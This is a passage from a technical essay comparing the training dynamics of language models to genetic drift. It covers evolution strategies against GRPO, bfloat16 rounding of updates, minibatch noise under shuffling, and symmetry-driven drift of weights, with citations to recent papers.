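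The plateau was flat only for the training tasks. On MMLU, a general knowledge test not used in training, Qwen scored 77.5 per cent at the start, 73.8 per cent after the four rounds of ES and 78.3 per cent after GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, its score rose by 2.2 points with ES and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. With 300 ES steps per task instead of 100, the model also lost much of what it had learned on earlier tasks. Hoy and colleagues suggest that wandering is harmless until the weights leave the region where the model's older abilities work. Similarly, a mutation that is neutral in one environment may be harmful in another.

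### What the GRPO runs leave open

The match with the random-walk formula is weaker evidence of flatness than it looks. Standardising the scores fixes the size of an ES step almost regardless of the landscape, so the match mainly shows that successive steps didn't cancel. Curvature makes steps cancel by pulling parameters back, but if the pull is so weak that it takes 10,000 steps to matter, the direction looks neutral in a run of 500.

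The theory for GRPO assumes gradient descent without noise on a bowl-shaped surface. Each step multiplies the distance from the bottom along a given direction by 1 − βλ, where β is the learning rate and λ is the curvature in that direction. In a flat direction λ is zero, so the factor is 1 and the parameters never move along it. The proof is sound, but the actual runs estimated their gradients from a sample of answers and used AdamW, a version of Adam, with a steadily decreasing learning rate.

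This matters for the main contrast between the two distance curves. GRPO's levelled off after about 50 of its 79 steps, whereas that of ES kept climbing. But a falling learning rate bends the curve by itself. If it falls in a straight line to zero, even a pure random walk has covered a share

1 − (1 − x)³

of its final squared distance after a fraction x of the run. At step 50 of 79 the share is already about 95 per cent. The levelling-off is therefore what one would see with or without wandering.

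Most of the 87-fold gap in total distance comes from step size, so the gap is not decisive either. An ES step typically moved each parameter by about 0.00014, whereas AdamW's steps in GRPO are usually no larger than the learning rate, which started at 0.00001. If GRPO had moved every parameter by the full learning rate in a random direction at each step, it would have travelled a distance of only about 3, compared with the 1.00 it actually travelled.

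The near-right angle between the changes also raises a difficulty for the theory. Hoy and colleagues explain the similar accuracy by saying that both methods find the same improvement and ES adds a random walk on top. If ES had made the whole of GRPO's change plus a random walk, the cosine of the angle between the two changes would be about 1/87, or 0.011. The measured cosine after Countdown was 0.0001, roughly a hundred times smaller. That is still several times the overlap two random directions would have, so the changes did share something. But either the methods improved the model in largely different ways, or most of GRPO's movement had little to do with the task. The experiment therefore shows that ES wanders almost as freely as a neutral walk would, but leaves open whether GRPO also moved along irrelevant directions.

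### Keeping evolution strategies from wandering

Engineers regard the wandering mainly as a fault. According to Hoy and colleagues, Abdi and colleagues had already found that ES caused more forgetting than GRPO in smaller models, and attributed this to ES's larger and less sparse changes. In *HYPER-ES*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) generalise the calculation to varying step sizes. If the part of each step at right angles to the gradient has an average squared length of ρ² before scaling, the accumulated squared distance is about ρ² times the sum of the squared step sizes.

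To avoid searching the full parameter space, Gu and colleagues first do up to ten short GRPO runs of seven steps each, on different parts of the training data, and keep the change each run made to the model. An evolutionary search then looks for the best combination of these changes. For a model with half a billion parameters, the search adjusts only 960 numbers. They report accuracy gains of up to 1 per cent over ordinary GRPO, with 10 per cent fewer gradient updates.

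Such a small gain does not show that wandering did much harm, especially since the method also changed several other things. The lemma also treats every direction at right angles to the gradient as irrelevant, although the loss may curve in such a direction and pull the model back. But the remedy shows that the random walk comes from how the directions are chosen. When they are chosen using gradients, the model does not move in any direction that none of the short runs moved along, just as in gradient descent.

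### Missing gradients and lost updates

The 88 per cent of parameters that GRPO left nearly unchanged look like frozen directions. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in published models from several developers. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with only 6 to 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

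They also tracked the weights across checkpoints in one training run that used a method called PRIME. About 72 per cent of the weights never changed, 8 per cent changed but returned to their original values, and 20 per cent ended up with new values. They attribute this to the model learning mostly from answers to which it already assigns high probability, which require little adjustment. Their finding that supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers also left about 90 per cent of the weights unchanged supports this.

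A weight can stay the same, however, even when it receives a gradient at every step. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99 per cent of parameters had a non-zero gradient at any given step of reinforcement learning. About 99 per cent of the weights still kept the same value after the step, because the updates were lost in rounding.

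Language models commonly run on weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Its representable values are further apart for larger numbers. Near 0.01 they are about 0.00006 apart. The closest value to 0.01 is 0.01001, and the next one up is 0.01007. At the learning rate that Miahi and Belilovsky used, a typical update is 0.000003. Adding this to 0.01001 gives 0.010013, which rounds back to 0.01001.

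The effect of such a small update depends on how the software stores the weights. If it stores only the bfloat16 values, the update is lost, and a thousand identical updates would still leave the weight at 0.01001. Most systems keep a more precise 32-bit copy for the optimiser and round it only when they run the model. The small updates then add up in the precise copy, and after about ten in the same direction the rounded weight jumps to 0.01007. In such a system, Miahi and Belilovsky still found that more than 99.4 per cent of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next, because few cross a rounding boundary in any one step.

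Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, isolated the effect of rounding on behaviour. They gave a model 64 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. After a single training step, the 32-bit version's accuracy rose from 17 to 84 per cent, while the bfloat16 version was still at 19 per cent after three steps. The gradient produced a very useful update, but hardly any of it reached the rounded weights.

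One proposal is to round at random. A number a quarter of the way from one representable value to the next rounds up with probability one quarter, so the rounded value is correct on average. Combined with a change in how the system calculates gradients, random rounding improved accuracy by an average of 6.1 points over 25 pairs of runs. It does not make weights wander as in genetic drift, because the system rounds afresh from the precise copy each time, so rounding errors do not build up in that copy. If weight decay is off, a weight that has never had a gradient does not even jitter, because it starts exactly on a representable value and stays there.

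It is less certain that rounding explains all of the unchanged weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that Mukherjee and colleagues missed some real changes, because they treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, and bfloat16 values near 0.001 are closer together than that. With a test that detects any change in the stored value, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged. Most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, as it should if the gradients exist but the updates are too small to change the stored values. Their paper and Miahi and Belilovsky's both cite an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which training entirely in 32 bits removed most or all of the sparsity.

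Zhu and colleagues nevertheless argue that rounding cannot be the whole cause. Their training software accumulates gradients in 32 bits, so small updates in a consistent direction should eventually add up to a visible change. They also compared five models that other groups had trained from the same starting point with different data and methods, and found that the changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. In one layer, 55 to 60 per cent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, against an expected 37 to 47 per cent. They conclude that reinforcement learning consistently concentrates its changes in certain regions of a model. That may be right, but rounding could also produce some of this overlap, because larger weights need larger updates before they change, and the same weights were large at the start of all five runs.

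Rounding may even have affected the ES results. A pure random walk of 100 steps would leave only about 0.6 per cent of Qwen's weights within 0.00001 of their original values, but Hoy and colleagues measured 3.8 per cent. If the weights were saved in bfloat16, rounding would have erased small changes in about 2 to 4 per cent of weights of typical size (0.01 to 0.02). One of Qwen's small sets of rescaling parameters also did not change at all in 500 steps. ES adds random numbers to every parameter, so this is hard to explain unless rounding removed them.

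The rounding threshold is a little like the cut-off for nearly neutral mutations, since a small enough advantage makes no difference in either case. But a mutation whose effect is far below 1/2N still spreads by chance, at close to the neutral rate. In a purely bfloat16 system, an update below the rounding threshold leaves the weight unchanged, and no random change replaces the lost update. You therefore cannot tell from the final model whether an unchanged weight had no gradient, gradients that cancelled out, or gradients too small to register. Finding out requires recording the gradients during training.

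## What minibatch noise samples, and what genetic drift samples

Unused weights don't change because no training example gives them a gradient. A weight can also matter to many examples without affecting the average loss, if changing it lowers the error on some examples and raises it equally on others. Gradient descent on all the data doesn't change such a weight either, but SGD does, because a small batch usually contains more examples of one kind than the other. These steps come from random sampling and average to zero, so an obvious objection is that minibatch noise is SGD's equivalent of genetic drift.

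### Where the noise is and where it vanishes

Take a direction v in parameter space, one unit long, and let aᵢ be the slope of example i's error along it. The average slope ā is the slope of the loss. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples, the variance of the slopes is

v·Σv = average of (aᵢ − ā)².

A batch averages the slopes of B examples. If it draws them independently, its noise along v has a variance of v·Σv/B.

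In a flat direction ā is zero, so v·Σv is the average of aᵢ², which is zero only if every slope aᵢ is zero. There is therefore no minibatch noise in a zero-gradient direction, where the slope is zero for every example, but there is noise in a direction where nonzero slopes average to zero. If half the examples have a slope of +1 and half have a slope of −1, then v·Σv is 1, and the average slope over a batch of 100 typically has a magnitude of about 0.1.

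The Wright-Fisher variance, p(1 − p)/2N, depends only on a variant's frequency p and the population size N, so a mutation in DNA with no function drifts like any other at the same frequency. Minibatch noise moves parameters only in directions along which the loss on some examples changes, and it grows with the size of those examples' gradients.

Σ also varies with the weights. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, study networks in which training has brought two interchangeable units close together. Once their weights are identical, every example gives both units the same gradient, so no batch can separate them. If swapping the units preserved only the average loss, and not the loss on each example, single batches could push them apart even though the average gradient would not. In a genome, by contrast, two identical copies of a gene soon differ, because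 copying errors occur in each independently.

Near a minimum, the noise tends to be weakest in the flattest directions. Suppose the error is half the squared difference between output and answer, and the outputs are all wrong by about the same small amount r. Each example's slope along v is then ±r times the rate at which its output changes along v. The noise variance v·Σv is therefore about r² times the average squared rate, and the curvature of the loss along v is approximately that average. Measurements broadly agree with this. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, cite a close match between noise and curvature in an image-recognition network and a reasonably good one in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. If the match were exact, a perfectly flat direction would have no noise. The weights can follow a free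 random walk along a direction only if it breaks this pattern, so that the examples have slopes that cancel but there is no curvature to pull the weights back.

### Independent draws and shuffled passes

The simplest such case has two training examples and one parameter x, with losses +x and −x. The average loss is zero everywhere, but the two examples' losses have slopes of +1 and −1. With batches of one example, each step moves x down or up by the learning rate η. If SGD draws the examples independently, x takes a random walk and after T steps is typically about η√T from its starting point. With η = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, that distance is about 1.

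In practice, most training software reshuffles the data before each pass, called an epoch, and goes through all of it in batches. With two examples, every epoch contains one step up and one step down, so x ends each epoch where it started. After 10,000 steps, x is back at its starting point and has never been more than 0.01 away.

Real datasets have many batches per epoch, but the noise still cancels. If the weights barely change during an epoch, the batch gradients average to the full gradient, so the noise terms add up to zero. Kühn and Rosenow show that the noise in any two batches of the same epoch must then have a correlation of −1/(M − 1), where M is the number of batches. For M = 1,000 this is only about −0.001, but the noise in the other 999 batches together cancels the noise in any one batch. In a flat direction, the weights move away and return within each epoch, and halfway through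 they are typically about 16 step lengths from where they began. Independent draws would take them about 141 step lengths away over 20 epochs.

Kühn and Rosenow tested this on a small image-recognition network with about 137,000 parameters. After training it for 100 epochs, they recorded its weights for 20 more epochs along the 5,000 directions in which the loss curved most. The measured correlations of the noise fitted the formula. In directions above a certain curvature, the weights varied about equally, as older theories predict, but below that curvature they varied less in flatter directions. The weights also moved steadily throughout, by a substantial amount compared with the noise. Kühn and Rosenow subtracted this motion before calculating the variances, and they warn that over longer periods the flat directions might vary more than their theory predicts.

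Shuffling can itself produce systematic motion. Suppose the two errors are +xy and −xy, where y is a second parameter. The average loss is still zero everywhere in the plane. A step on the first example changes x to x − ηy and y to y − ηx. The step on the second example uses the gradient at this new position, so it does not quite undo the first. Whichever example comes first, each epoch multiplies both parameters by 1 − η². With η = 0.1, they halve about every 69 epochs, moving towards x = y = 0, where both examples have zero gradient. Drawing examples independently leaves the average position unchanged, and gradient descent on all the data does not move at all.

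*On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) proves a general version of this result. Averaged over the possible shuffles, an epoch has the same effect as the same number of steps with independent draws, plus a small extra step. Along flat directions, this extra step reduces the variance of the gradients. The proof assumes that the weights do not move far in the period it covers. When that holds, shuffling replaces much of the random walk with slow, predictable movement.

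### Single-pass pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. If the model reads each document only once, no later step cancels an earlier one, so independent draws are the right comparison. A commenter on the LessWrong post *SGD's Bias* points out that text prediction always involves some errors, which keep adding noise to the gradients even after long training. A network that fits every example perfectly has no such errors, and a later section covers how its parameters change.

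This is changing somewhat, because public text is growing more slowly than training sets. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, report that pretraining increasingly repeats data. In their main experiments, a token in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one, and after roughly four to ten epochs, depending on the training budget, repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones on average.

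Repeating the data does not guarantee that the noise cancels. The formula for shuffled epochs holds only if the weights stay nearly the same for a whole epoch, but a language model may change a lot between its first and second pass over a document. The order of repetition also matters, because if a run repeats one portion of the data several times before moving to the next, that portion keeps pushing the weights in its own direction before the others can compensate. Chai and Xiong found that replaying portions consecutively raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading out the same repeats, although they did not measure wandering.

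### One model and many examples

Even when SGD takes a true random walk, it samples something different from what genetic drift samples. The Wright-Fisher model draws copies of a gene, which make up the next generation, whereas SGD draws training examples on which to test the one existing model.

Sampling error therefore accumulates differently in genetic drift and minibatch training. If chance raises a variant from 50 to 60 per cent of a population, the next generation starts from 60 per cent. A batch may contain 60 per cent cat pictures when the whole dataset contains 50 per cent, but the expected share in the next batch is still 50 per cent because it is drawn from the same dataset. The unusual batch has a lasting effect only on the weights.

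This is also why minibatch noise disappears when a batch contains every example once, which gives the exact gradient, but drift continues even when a generation is as large as the one before it. Some copies still leave several descendants while others leave none.

A single training run has no competing variants, so no variant has a frequency that could drift, and none can reach fixation. Calling each weight's current value "fixed" would change the meaning of fixation, which is the alternative to a variant being lost. Ten models trained with different random seeds are replicates, like isolated populations founded from the same stock. They don't form one population, because no run grows at another's expense. An engineer who keeps the best run is applying selection, but only after the noise has affected training.

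Frank calls SGD a "quasi-population method" because averaging several local gradients estimates the force on a population. This fairly describes how a batch estimates a slope, but all of those gradients belong to the same model, so the batch contains no variation for genetic drift to act on.

Batch size resembles population size in that the variance of minibatch noise is inversely proportional to batch size, just as the variance of genetic drift is inversely proportional to population size. In some algorithms the two sizes are the same. In *Natural Variational Annealing for Multimodal Optimization* (2025), a minibatch consists of candidate solutions from a search distribution, so its size is the size of a population. Other algorithms have both a batch and a separate population. The one in *Limited Evaluation Evolutionary Optimization of Large Neural Networks* (2018) picks a batch of training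 data in each generation and scores a population of networks on it. Batch size is then the number of examples each network is tested on, while population size is the number of networks competing. Enlarging either improved accuracy. *The Dynamics of a Genetic Algorithm for a Simple Learning Problem* derives how to change the population size to remove the effects of noise from small batches. One size can therefore make up for the other in a search, even though they count different things.

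Population size also cancels out of Kimura's substitution rate, whereas batch size remains in the mean squared distance that a weight wanders,

η²T × v·Σv/B.

Batch size does cancel if an engineer raises η in proportion to B, a common rule for SGD, and keeps the total number of training examples fixed, because the number of steps T then falls as 1/B. But this cancellation depends on the engineer's choice of settings, whereas Kimura's is automatic.

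### Selection that fluctuates

Minibatch noise is more like selection that changes with the environment than like genetic drift. Suppose a dark shell helps snails survive in cool years and harms them equally in warm years. These effects average out over many years, but shell colour still affects survival in any single year, just as a step along v may reduce the error on one batch and increase it on the next. If shell colour never affected survival, genetic drift would still change how common dark shells are, but changes in the weather would not.

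In *Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Continuous Time*, Latz (2020) represents SGD as a smooth descent whose target switches at random between parts of the data. Latz notes that researchers also use the same type of process to model clonal populations in fluctuating environments.

A larger population does not average out fluctuations in conditions that all its members share. If a variant has a 10 per cent advantage in one year and a 10 per cent disadvantage in another, its frequency moves from 0.5 by about 0.025 a year, whatever the population size. Genetic drift in a population of 50,000 typically moves it by only 0.0016 per generation.

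Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, model minibatching in an evolving population, but give each individual its own conditions. In every generation, each individual draws an environment at random, and this determines its fitness. The population then reproduces by the Wright-Fisher rule, with occasional mutations, and the next generation draws new environments. When selection is strong and mutation weak, the main effect is to change the effective population size to about

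Ne ≈ N / (1 + V/f²),

where f is mean fitness and V is the variance of fitness across environments. Luck with the environment adds to the ordinary luck of reproduction. If half the environments give a fitness of 0.5 and half give 1.5, V/f² is 0.25, and a population of 500 drifts like one of 400.

This is real genetic drift, and it also affects variants that make no difference in any environment. In simulations with 128 individuals, the random assignment favoured generalists, whose fitness varied less between environments, even though specialists had higher average fitness. Ferretti and colleagues compare this with the way minibatches can steer SGD towards solutions that generalise. In their model, however, the overall environment stays constant, and chance determines which individual meets which conditions. SGD trains only one model, and the whole batch acts on it. The formula for Ne therefore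 describes what minibatching does to a population and cannot give a population size for SGD.

Biologists have disagreed about whether fluctuating selection is a kind of drift. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright came to count random fluctuations in selection, mutation and migration as types of drift. In 1963 Cain and Currey objected that biologists should classify processes by their biological significance, and proposed the separate term "sampling drift", which Wright later adopted. Minibatch noise is a kind of drift in Wright's broader sense. But Kimura's calculation depends on sampling drift, so calling minibatch noise "drift" does not give SGD the baseline that his calculation provides.

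### Weak gradients and nearly neutral mutations

Noise can also hide a small average gradient, somewhat as genetic drift overwhelms weak selection. Suppose the average slope along v is g, the slopes of single examples have a standard deviation of σ, and both stay constant. After T steps with independent draws, the systematic motion amounts to ηgT and the random wandering to about ησ√(T/B). The two are equal when

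T = σ²/(Bg²).

With g = 0.001, σ = 1 and B = 100, the systematic motion catches up with the wandering after 10,000 steps, when each has moved the weight by about 10η. After a million steps, the systematic motion is 1,000η and the wandering only 100η. The crossover point doesn't depend on the learning rate, and it takes a million examples to reach whatever the batch size.

Genetic drift usually determines whether a nearly neutral mutation is fixed or lost before selection has had much effect. Near p = 0.5, selection changes the frequency by about s/8 per generation, while drift adds a variance of 1/(8N). Selection therefore needs about 8/(Ns²) generations for its cumulative effect to equal the standard deviation of the change from drift. For s = 0.001 in a population of 500, that is 16,000 generations, but a neutral mutation that reaches fixation takes only about 2,000. In a population of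 50,000, selection needs only about 160 generations, which is too few for drift to fix or eliminate the mutation.

SGD has no such limit, because a wandering weight never reaches fixation. If the average gradient stays constant, even a small one will eventually move the weight further than the noise does, unless the engineer stops the run or lowers the learning rate first. Over a run of 100,000 steps with the same σ and B, the noise would move the weight further for average gradients smaller than about 0.0003. This cut-off depends on how long training lasts, whereas the cut-off for nearly neutral mutations depends on population size.

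Shuffling can remove almost all of the delay. With 50,000 examples in batches of 100, one epoch is 500 steps. If the gradients stay constant, the noise cancels over each epoch and the weight moves by exactly 0.5η. Independent draws would add random movement of about 2.2η, which would hide that change.

Engineers use a similar ratio to choose the batch size. The simplified "noise scale" is the total variance of the gradient over all directions, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. It estimates the batch size at which signal and noise are equal overall. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the largest batch size that did not noticeably worsen training, measured directly on language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The measured batch size levelled off at about 4,096 documents, and the noise scale was several orders of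 magnitude smaller. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats the noise scale as a useful intuition and not an exact estimate.

The simple formula assumes plain SGD and equal curvature in all directions, which is one reason to treat it with caution. The full formula weights each direction by its curvature, so perfectly flat directions contribute nothing. That makes sense for predicting the loss, but it means neither formula estimates how far a model wanders along flat directions.

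### How far the analogy goes

The analogy works best for a single-pass run with a constant learning rate, along a direction that has no curvature and in which the slopes of different examples cancel. SGD wanders at random along such a direction. If v·Σv stays constant, measuring it lets us predict how widely runs with different seeds will spread. *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium* (2023) explains that effective population size controls the size of the fluctuations in simple models of evolution, as temperature does for a folding protein. One can ask whether SGD settles into a comparable steady state.

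Kucharavy and colleagues cite evidence that minibatch noise helps networks generalise and that its exact distribution makes little difference. If that is right, a loose comparison between minibatch noise and genetic drift could be good enough for explaining generalisation, despite their differences.

Biologists can estimate the effective population size from DNA with no known function and use it as a neutral baseline for studying a gene, because genetic drift acts on both. Minibatch noise provides no such baseline, because its strength in one direction can't be inferred from its strength in another. Predicting how far the noise will move a weight requires first measuring how the loss on each training example changes with that weight.

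## Symmetry directions: a steady push where drift would wander

The network's architecture guarantees that the loss on every example stays the same along some directions, so no measurement is needed to establish this. If you double a ReLU's incoming weights and bias, its output doubles. Halving the weights that carry this output to the next layer cancels the change, so the network computes the same function. Any positive factor works in place of 2, so there is a continuous path of parameter settings with identical outputs. The direction of this path at a given point is a symmetry direction.

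SGD pushes the weights along many symmetry directions in a predictable way, with hardly any randomness, even though these directions are where one would most expect to find something like neutral drift. Moving along them leaves the network's output unchanged for every possible input, while other flat directions may be flat only for the training data. Symmetries are also common. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists them for most standard components, including the attention layers of transformers.

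### Gradients at right angles

Let Q(w, ρ) be the weights after a symmetry change of size ρ, with Q(w, 0) = w. The error on example i is the same for every ρ:

ℓᵢ(Q(w, ρ)) = ℓᵢ(w).

The right-hand side does not depend on ρ, so the derivative of the left-hand side must be zero. At ρ = 0 the chain rule turns this into

∇ℓᵢ(w) · v(w) = 0,

where v(w) is the direction in which the weights begin to move. The gradient of every example is therefore perpendicular to the symmetry direction, and so is the average over any batch. Minibatch noise has no component along v(w) either, so v·Σv = 0.

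The unused directions in linear regression had the same property, and the weights never moved along them. But those directions were the same everywhere, whereas a symmetry direction usually turns as the weights change. A simple example is a linear unit with one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, whose output is ab. Multiplying a by some factor and dividing b by it leaves ab unchanged, so the settings with a given output lie on a curve. The direction along the curve through (a, b) is (a, −b), which is (3, −1) at the point (3, 1) and (1, −1) at (1, 1).

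Suppose the desired output is y and the error is ½(ab − y)². If r is the residual ab − y, the slope of the error is rb with respect to a and ra with respect to b. Multiplying the first slope by a and the second by −b, then adding, gives rab − rab = 0, as expected.

The imbalance a² − b² shows where on the curve the weights are. On the curve ab = 3, it is 8 at (3, 1), zero at (1.73, 1.73) and −8 at (1, 3). If training took infinitely small steps, the imbalance would change at a rate of

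2a(−rb) − 2b(−ra) = 0.

Training would move the weights from one curve to another until the output was right, but the imbalance would keep its starting value. This is similar to Noether's theorem in physics, by which each continuous symmetry of a physical system has a corresponding conserved quantity.

### What a real step does

Actual training takes steps of finite size. One step changes a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra, so the new imbalance is

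(a − ηrb)² − (b − ηra)² = (a² − b²)(1 − η²r²).

The terms proportional to η cancel because the gradient is perpendicular to the symmetry direction, but the terms in η² remain. With a = 3, b = 1, η = 0.1 and r = 1, the weights become 2.9 and 0.7, and the imbalance falls from 8 to 7.92. With r = −1, they become 3.1 and 1.3, and the imbalance is again 7.92. A residual of 0.5 would reduce it to 7.98, and a residual of 2 would reduce it to 7.68. Which example is drawn affects how much the imbalance shrinks, but it shrinks in every case as long as η|r| is below 1.

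Fisher overlooked this kind of effect in 1922. The noise in a and b averages to zero, but the imbalance depends on their squares, and the noise in the squares does not average to zero.

Suppose the desired outputs vary between examples, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. At (3, 1) the average residual is zero, so gradient descent on all the data stays there. SGD with batches of one and η = 0.01 reduces the imbalance from 8 to about 2.8 in 10,000 steps. Runs with different random seeds would differ from this figure by only about 0.04, so there is little wandering. The systematic motion grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. A smaller learning rate does not make the random part larger relative to the systematic part, because both are proportional to η².

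Genetic drift makes isolated populations diverge even if they start identical. SGD instead brings runs together along this curve, and those that start at (3, 1) and (1, 3) both end near (1.73, 1.73). Neutral sites in a genome can also change in a predictable direction, for instance if mutation turns one DNA letter into another more often than the reverse, but drift still acts on them.

Shuffling the data doesn't remove the push. The noise terms nearly cancel over an epoch, but the push depends on the squared gradients, which add up whatever order the examples come in.

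The push doesn't strictly require noise either. If every example had the answer 2, gradient descent from (3, 1) with η = 0.1 would start with a residual of 1, and its first step would reduce the imbalance to 7.92. But the residual would then be only 0.03, and all later steps together would reduce the imbalance by less than 0.0001. SGD keeps reducing the imbalance as long as individual examples have residuals, even if these average to zero. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the same descent takes ten times as many steps, but each changes the imbalance by a hundredth as much, so the total change is a tenth as large. This is why the imbalance is constant in the limit of infinitely small steps.

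### Weights whose length does not matter

Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's total so that it has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one over the batch. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by any positive factor then makes no difference to the output. The symmetry direction is w itself, pointing straight out from the origin, and the gradient g of any batch is perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras' theorem,

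|w − ηg|² = |w|² + η²|g|².

If w = (3, 4), g = (0.8, −0.6) and η = 0.1, the squared length of w grows from 25 to 25.01. Without weight decay, no batch can make the weights shorter. Weight decay shortens them at every step, so their length can settle where this shrinkage equals the growth from the gradient steps.

The growth slows as w gets longer. If w is twice as long, a given change turns it through half the angle, so the gradient is half as large. In the example, the length takes nearly 19,000 steps to double from 5 to 10 if nothing else changes the size of the gradient.

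By then the network learns more slowly. Each step is half as long as at first and the weights are twice as long, so a step turns them through only a quarter of the angle, and only their direction affects the output. Movement along a symmetry direction can therefore change how a network responds to further training without changing its current output.

Softmax, the function that converts a classifier's scores into probabilities, has a symmetry that produces no push. It depends only on the differences between the scores, so adding the same number to all the biases that feed into it has no effect. The direction of this change is (1, 1, …, 1) whatever the weights are. Gradient steps are always perpendicular to it, so without weight decay the sum of the biases stays exactly at its starting value for any learning rate. A push arises only where the symmetry direction changes with the weights.

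Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, tested these predictions on VGG-16, an image-recognition network with millions of parameters. They trained it for 100 epochs with η = 0.1 and batches of 256, and tracked three kinds of quantity that infinitely small steps would conserve:

- sums of weights just before the softmax
- squared lengths of weights under batch normalisation
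- differences in squared length between neighbouring layers, in a version of the network without batch normalisation

The formulas for finite steps fitted the measured curves almost perfectly. Without weight decay, the squared lengths grew throughout training.

Kunin and colleagues predicted the softmax sums using only the starting values and the strength of weight decay. For the other two quantities, they also needed the gradient sizes recorded during training. The match confirms the arithmetic on a realistic network, but it does not let anyone calculate in advance how far the weights will move. Kimura's substitution rate, by comparison, requires only the mutation rate.

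### The balance point

In the ab model, the push ends where the two weights are equal. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that there is a point where the push ends for every symmetry whose direction at w is Aw, where A is a symmetric matrix (unchanged when its rows and columns are swapped). For the ab model, A has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it turns (a, b) into (a, −b). For weights under batch normalisation, A is the identity matrix. The conserved quantity is C = w·Aw, which is a² − b² in the first case and |w|² in the second.

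A step with batch gradient g changes this quantity by

−2η g·Aw + η² g·Ag = η² g·Ag,

since g is perpendicular to Aw. Averaging over batches gives the expected change. Formulas for this differ by factors of two, even within the paper. With C = w·Aw, batch size B and time t equal to η times the number of steps, the equation in the absence of weight decay is

dC/dt = (η/B) × Tr[ΣA],

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The equation comes from a standard approximation that treats SGD as a continuous path with random kicks. The kicks affect individual weights, but their direct effect on C is zero because they are perpendicular to Aw. The noise therefore contributes only a definite rate of change.

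Noise in directions where A has positive eigenvalues raises C, and noise in directions where they are negative lowers it. In the ab model, noise in a therefore raises the imbalance and noise in b lowers it. The gradient for a is rb and the gradient for b is ra, so the smaller weight gets larger gradients and stronger noise. On average, this shrinks the gap between the squares of the two weights.

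The general proof follows the same reasoning. Moving a distance λ along the symmetry path multiplies the weights by e^(λA) and the gradients by e^(−λA). If μᵢ are the eigenvalues of A and σᵢ² is the noise variance along each eigenvector at λ = 0, then

Tr[ΣA] = sum of μᵢσᵢ² e^(−2λμᵢ).

Every term with noise in it falls as λ increases, whether μᵢ is positive or negative, so the sum can pass through zero only once. Since C rises with λ, the push is downwards above this balance point and upwards below it. If all the eigenvalues are positive, as they are under batch normalisation, the sum never reaches zero at any finite distance, and the length of the weights keeps growing.

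According to the theorem, each path has exactly one balance point, but that point can move while the rest of the network is still learning. Ziyin and colleagues prove that C catches up with it only under further conditions, including one on how the point moves.

The incoming and outgoing weights can have different lengths at the balance point. In a linear network with 100 inputs, one hidden unit and 10 outputs, the incoming weights at that point have ten times the squared length of the outgoing ones if all inputs vary equally and all outputs have equally noisy targets. Weight decay alone would make the two lengths equal. Unequal noise would move the balance point. The path is neutral in that moving along it doesn't change the output, but the position SGD pushes the weights toward depends on the data.

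### Two time scales

Training takes much longer to reach balance than to reduce the loss. Measured in t, the time to reduce the loss doesn't depend on the strength of the noise, whereas C approaches balance at a rate proportional to η/B. In the ab model at (3, 1) with η = 0.01 and batches of one, an error in the average output falls to about a third within 10 steps, while the imbalance takes about 10,000 steps to fall by the same factor. With batches of 100, the imbalance would take about a million steps.

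If η/B is large, the weights stay close to balance from early in training. If it is small, the network first learns the task and then moves slowly along the symmetry path, and training may well end before it gets far. In that case the network keeps most of its initial imbalance, so its final position reflects the random starting values more than the push, but it still does not come from a random walk.

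Many symmetries in real networks are only approximate. A small extra term in the loss can make one position on the path slightly better than the others, with a curvature h that pulls the weights towards it. According to Ziyin and colleagues, when this pull is strong compared with the noise, the weights settle at a distance from the best position proportional to η/(Bh). When the pull is very weak, they settle near the balance point instead. A weak slope along a symmetry path therefore competes with another systematic push, rather than with chance as weak selection on a nearly neutral mutation does, so the weights end up in a predictable place between the best position and the balance point.

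### Tests on small networks

Ziyin and colleagues tested the theorem on matrix factorisation, the task of finding two matrices whose product fits the data. They trained a linear network with 30 inputs, 40 hidden units and 30 outputs to reproduce its inputs from noisy targets. At balance, a matrix calculated from the first layer's weights should equal one calculated from the second layer's. They tracked ten entries of the difference between these matrices. Under SGD, all ten moved close to zero and then fluctuated slightly. Gradient descent on all the data, from the same starting weights, ended up about an order of magnitude away from the solutions SGD found.

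In theory, full-batch gradient descent has balance points too, because its steps are also finite. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that models reach these points much more easily with SGD. That fits the ab model, where the push from gradient descent almost vanished after the first step.

In another experiment, they trained deep linear networks on images of handwritten digits without weight decay. The intermediate layers converged to the same size whether they started out equal or at different random sizes. A random walk would not erase the initial differences.

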